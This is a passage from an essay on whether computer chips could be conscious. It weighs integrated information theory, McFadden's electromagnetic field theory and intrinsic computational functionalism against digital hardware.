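The new requirement is also hard to reconcile with the theory's earlier account of large complexes. In 2023 Albantakis and colleagues wrote that such complexes need units that interact with little randomness, and cited evidence that neurons in well-controlled conditions are nearly deterministic. Mayner and colleagues now require a balance between determinism and randomness. They analyse one family of systems in which the present state favours a single next state and all the others are equally likely. For ten units, their formula gives the highest value, 2 ibits, when the favoured state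 has a probability of only one quarter. Reducing a chip's error rate moves the hardware further from that balance.

Mayner and colleagues reply that the uncertainty they require is the system's own, not noise added from outside. They connect it with research suggesting that brains operate between rigid order and randomness. A nearly deterministic neuron could still contribute to such a balance if each macro state covered many of its detailed firing patterns. The same reasoning applies to circuits, though, so reliable gates do not rule out a high φs at some coarser grain, and evidence against a high φs has to come from the wiring.

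### Is the electromagnetic field a better candidate?

The biologist Johnjoe McFadden thinks that consciousness is located in the brain's electromagnetic field. McFadden (2023) explains in *Carving Nature at Its Joints* that firing neurons disturb this field. The disturbances tend to cancel out when neurons fire out of step, but when neurons fire together, the disturbances reinforce one another and the field combines information from neurons all over the brain. In McFadden's cemi field theory, the field also affects when neurons fire, and so causes the actions that people experience as willed.

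McFadden applied a related argument to computers in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (2020). A logic gate's output depends on several inputs, but the inputs arrive at separate places and the output follows later as a single bit. McFadden calls this integration in time. He argues that a conscious thought must hold complex information together at one moment, which requires integration in space, and that a field can provide this. If he is right, adding feedback between gates would not provide it, because the information would still never be together in one physical state.

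In IIT, information does not have to be in one place. φs depends on how units affect one another from one update to the next, which is close to what McFadden calls integration in time. McFadden's contrast between gates and fields also has a problem. The field at a single point is the sum of contributions from many sources, and each source's contribution cannot be identified from the sum alone. Identifying them requires comparing the field at several points, and a signal takes time to travel between those points.

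Gates and fields cannot be cleanly separated in a chip, because field-effect transistors work through electric fields and a node's voltage is already a coarse description of the field around it. McFadden's proposal differs mainly in treating the field of the whole system as one thing.

IIT could in principle assess that field too, if an analyst divided it into small regions with two states each. The time step would have to be very short, because a change in the field travels about 1.5 mm through a chip's insulation in 10 picoseconds and would pass through many regions within one gate delay. If the regions were one micrometre apart, each time step could last only about seven femtoseconds (7 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Neighbouring regions affect each other in both directions, so the model could contain complexes that a circuit diagram does not show. Field theories therefore strengthen the earlier worry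 about the smallest units, even for a reader who doubts that fields integrate information in a special way.

McFadden's theory does not imply that ordinary chips are conscious, because it requires the field to act back on the system that produces it. He estimates that a field can influence a neuron only if it changes the voltage across the cell membrane by more than about 13 microvolts, the size of thermal fluctuations. Voltages measured outside neurons range from about 1 to 1,000 microvolts, so he considers such influence feasible in a brain. Chip designers use noise margins to keep stray fields from changing bits, so the overall field normally has no influence on what a computer does.

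McFadden judges theories of consciousness partly by whether they agree with the common view of which things are conscious, and he includes computers among the things that are not. This is a reasonable check on a theory of the brain, but it cannot provide independent evidence about chips because it already assumes that computers are not conscious.

### Can computational states belong to the hardware?

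*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* accepts IIT's demand that the relevant structure belong to the system itself, but argues that computational states can meet it. A way of grouping physical states counts as intrinsic on this view if it satisfies five conditions:

- Physical processes inside the system carry out the transitions between groups.
- Interventions change the groups in a lawful way.
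- Renaming the variables changes nothing.
- Each group has its own causal role.
- The present group, together with the inputs and any intervention, determines the next group.

The final condition, called closure, is close to the engineer's reason for trusting bits. It gives very different results from IIT's rules:

| Description | Closed? | Do its states belong to valid IIT units? |
|---|---|---|
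| Register bits at each clock edge | yes, if every path meets the timing rule | no, if the analysis starts from latches |
| Simulated bits in the 117-unit computer, every eight updates | yes | no, according to its designers |
| Combinations of a clock and a dial | yes | no |

The clock and dial show why closure alone is too weak. The other conditions exclude them if the automaton has separate parts. To change one bit of a two-bit automaton and leave the other alone, an experimenter would have to move the clock and dial to a different combination of settings for each value of the other bit, so no single component plays the role of the bit being changed. A register bit passes this test because an experimenter can change one flip-flop without touching its neighbours.

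The paper's main theorem states that a machine that realises the same intrinsic organisation as a brain shares every conscious property that depends only on that organisation. The paper acknowledges that this follows almost immediately from its definitions. The disagreement is over the assumption that consciousness depends on such organisation, and over what counts as the same organisation.

The second question is hard to answer for the 117-unit computer. An experimenter can set each of its four data registers separately, but can also change one partway through a simulated step. The system it simulates completes each step in a single update, so it has no equivalent intervention. The theorem requires a one-to-one match between the interventions on the two systems, so it applies only if someone can justify excluding the mid-step interventions.

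The paper allows only interventions that belong to the system's own physical organisation. Changing a register halfway through a step seems to qualify, since it involves the same hardware as any other change. The paper leaves open whether stored-program computers meet its standard and how to choose a grain. IIT has a definite rule for both choices, though nobody can carry out the full calculation. The functionalist approach is easier to apply to a real chip but gives less guidance on choosing between competing descriptions.

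The two theories also start from opposite idealisations. The functionalist paper works out its mathematics for deterministic systems with finitely many states, so a perfect digital machine is its simplest case. Under the 2025 formula, such a machine has no integrated information.

### Does integrated information peak at single gates?

*Life as Plasmas* uses IIT to reach the opposite conclusion about simulations. It bases this on the claim that exclusion makes integrated information peak in single feed-forward gates. That claim conflicts with IIT's result that feed-forward systems have zero integrated information.

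A feed-forward gate's present output does not affect its own next output, so its φs is zero with or without noise. Marshall and colleagues published an example of this lack of effect in a pair of noisy AND units, where changing one unit when both are at 0 does not alter that unit's own next state.

Exclusion cannot change this result, because it only selects between overlapping systems that already have a positive φs. It does not favour small systems either. Albantakis and colleagues describe a ring of six units, each copying the one before it with some noise. The whole ring is a complex with a φs of 1.74, since no smaller set of its units contains a full loop. A gate could have a positive φs if its output fed back into its own input, but then it would no longer be feed-forward.

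*Life as Plasmas* also argues that random noise physically tests the alternatives open to a natural system, while a computer's alternatives remain untested. IIT requires only that an experimenter could impose each state, even if the tests never happen, and this is possible for the nodes of a chip. Those nodes are also subject to thermal noise, though it hardly ever flips a bit.
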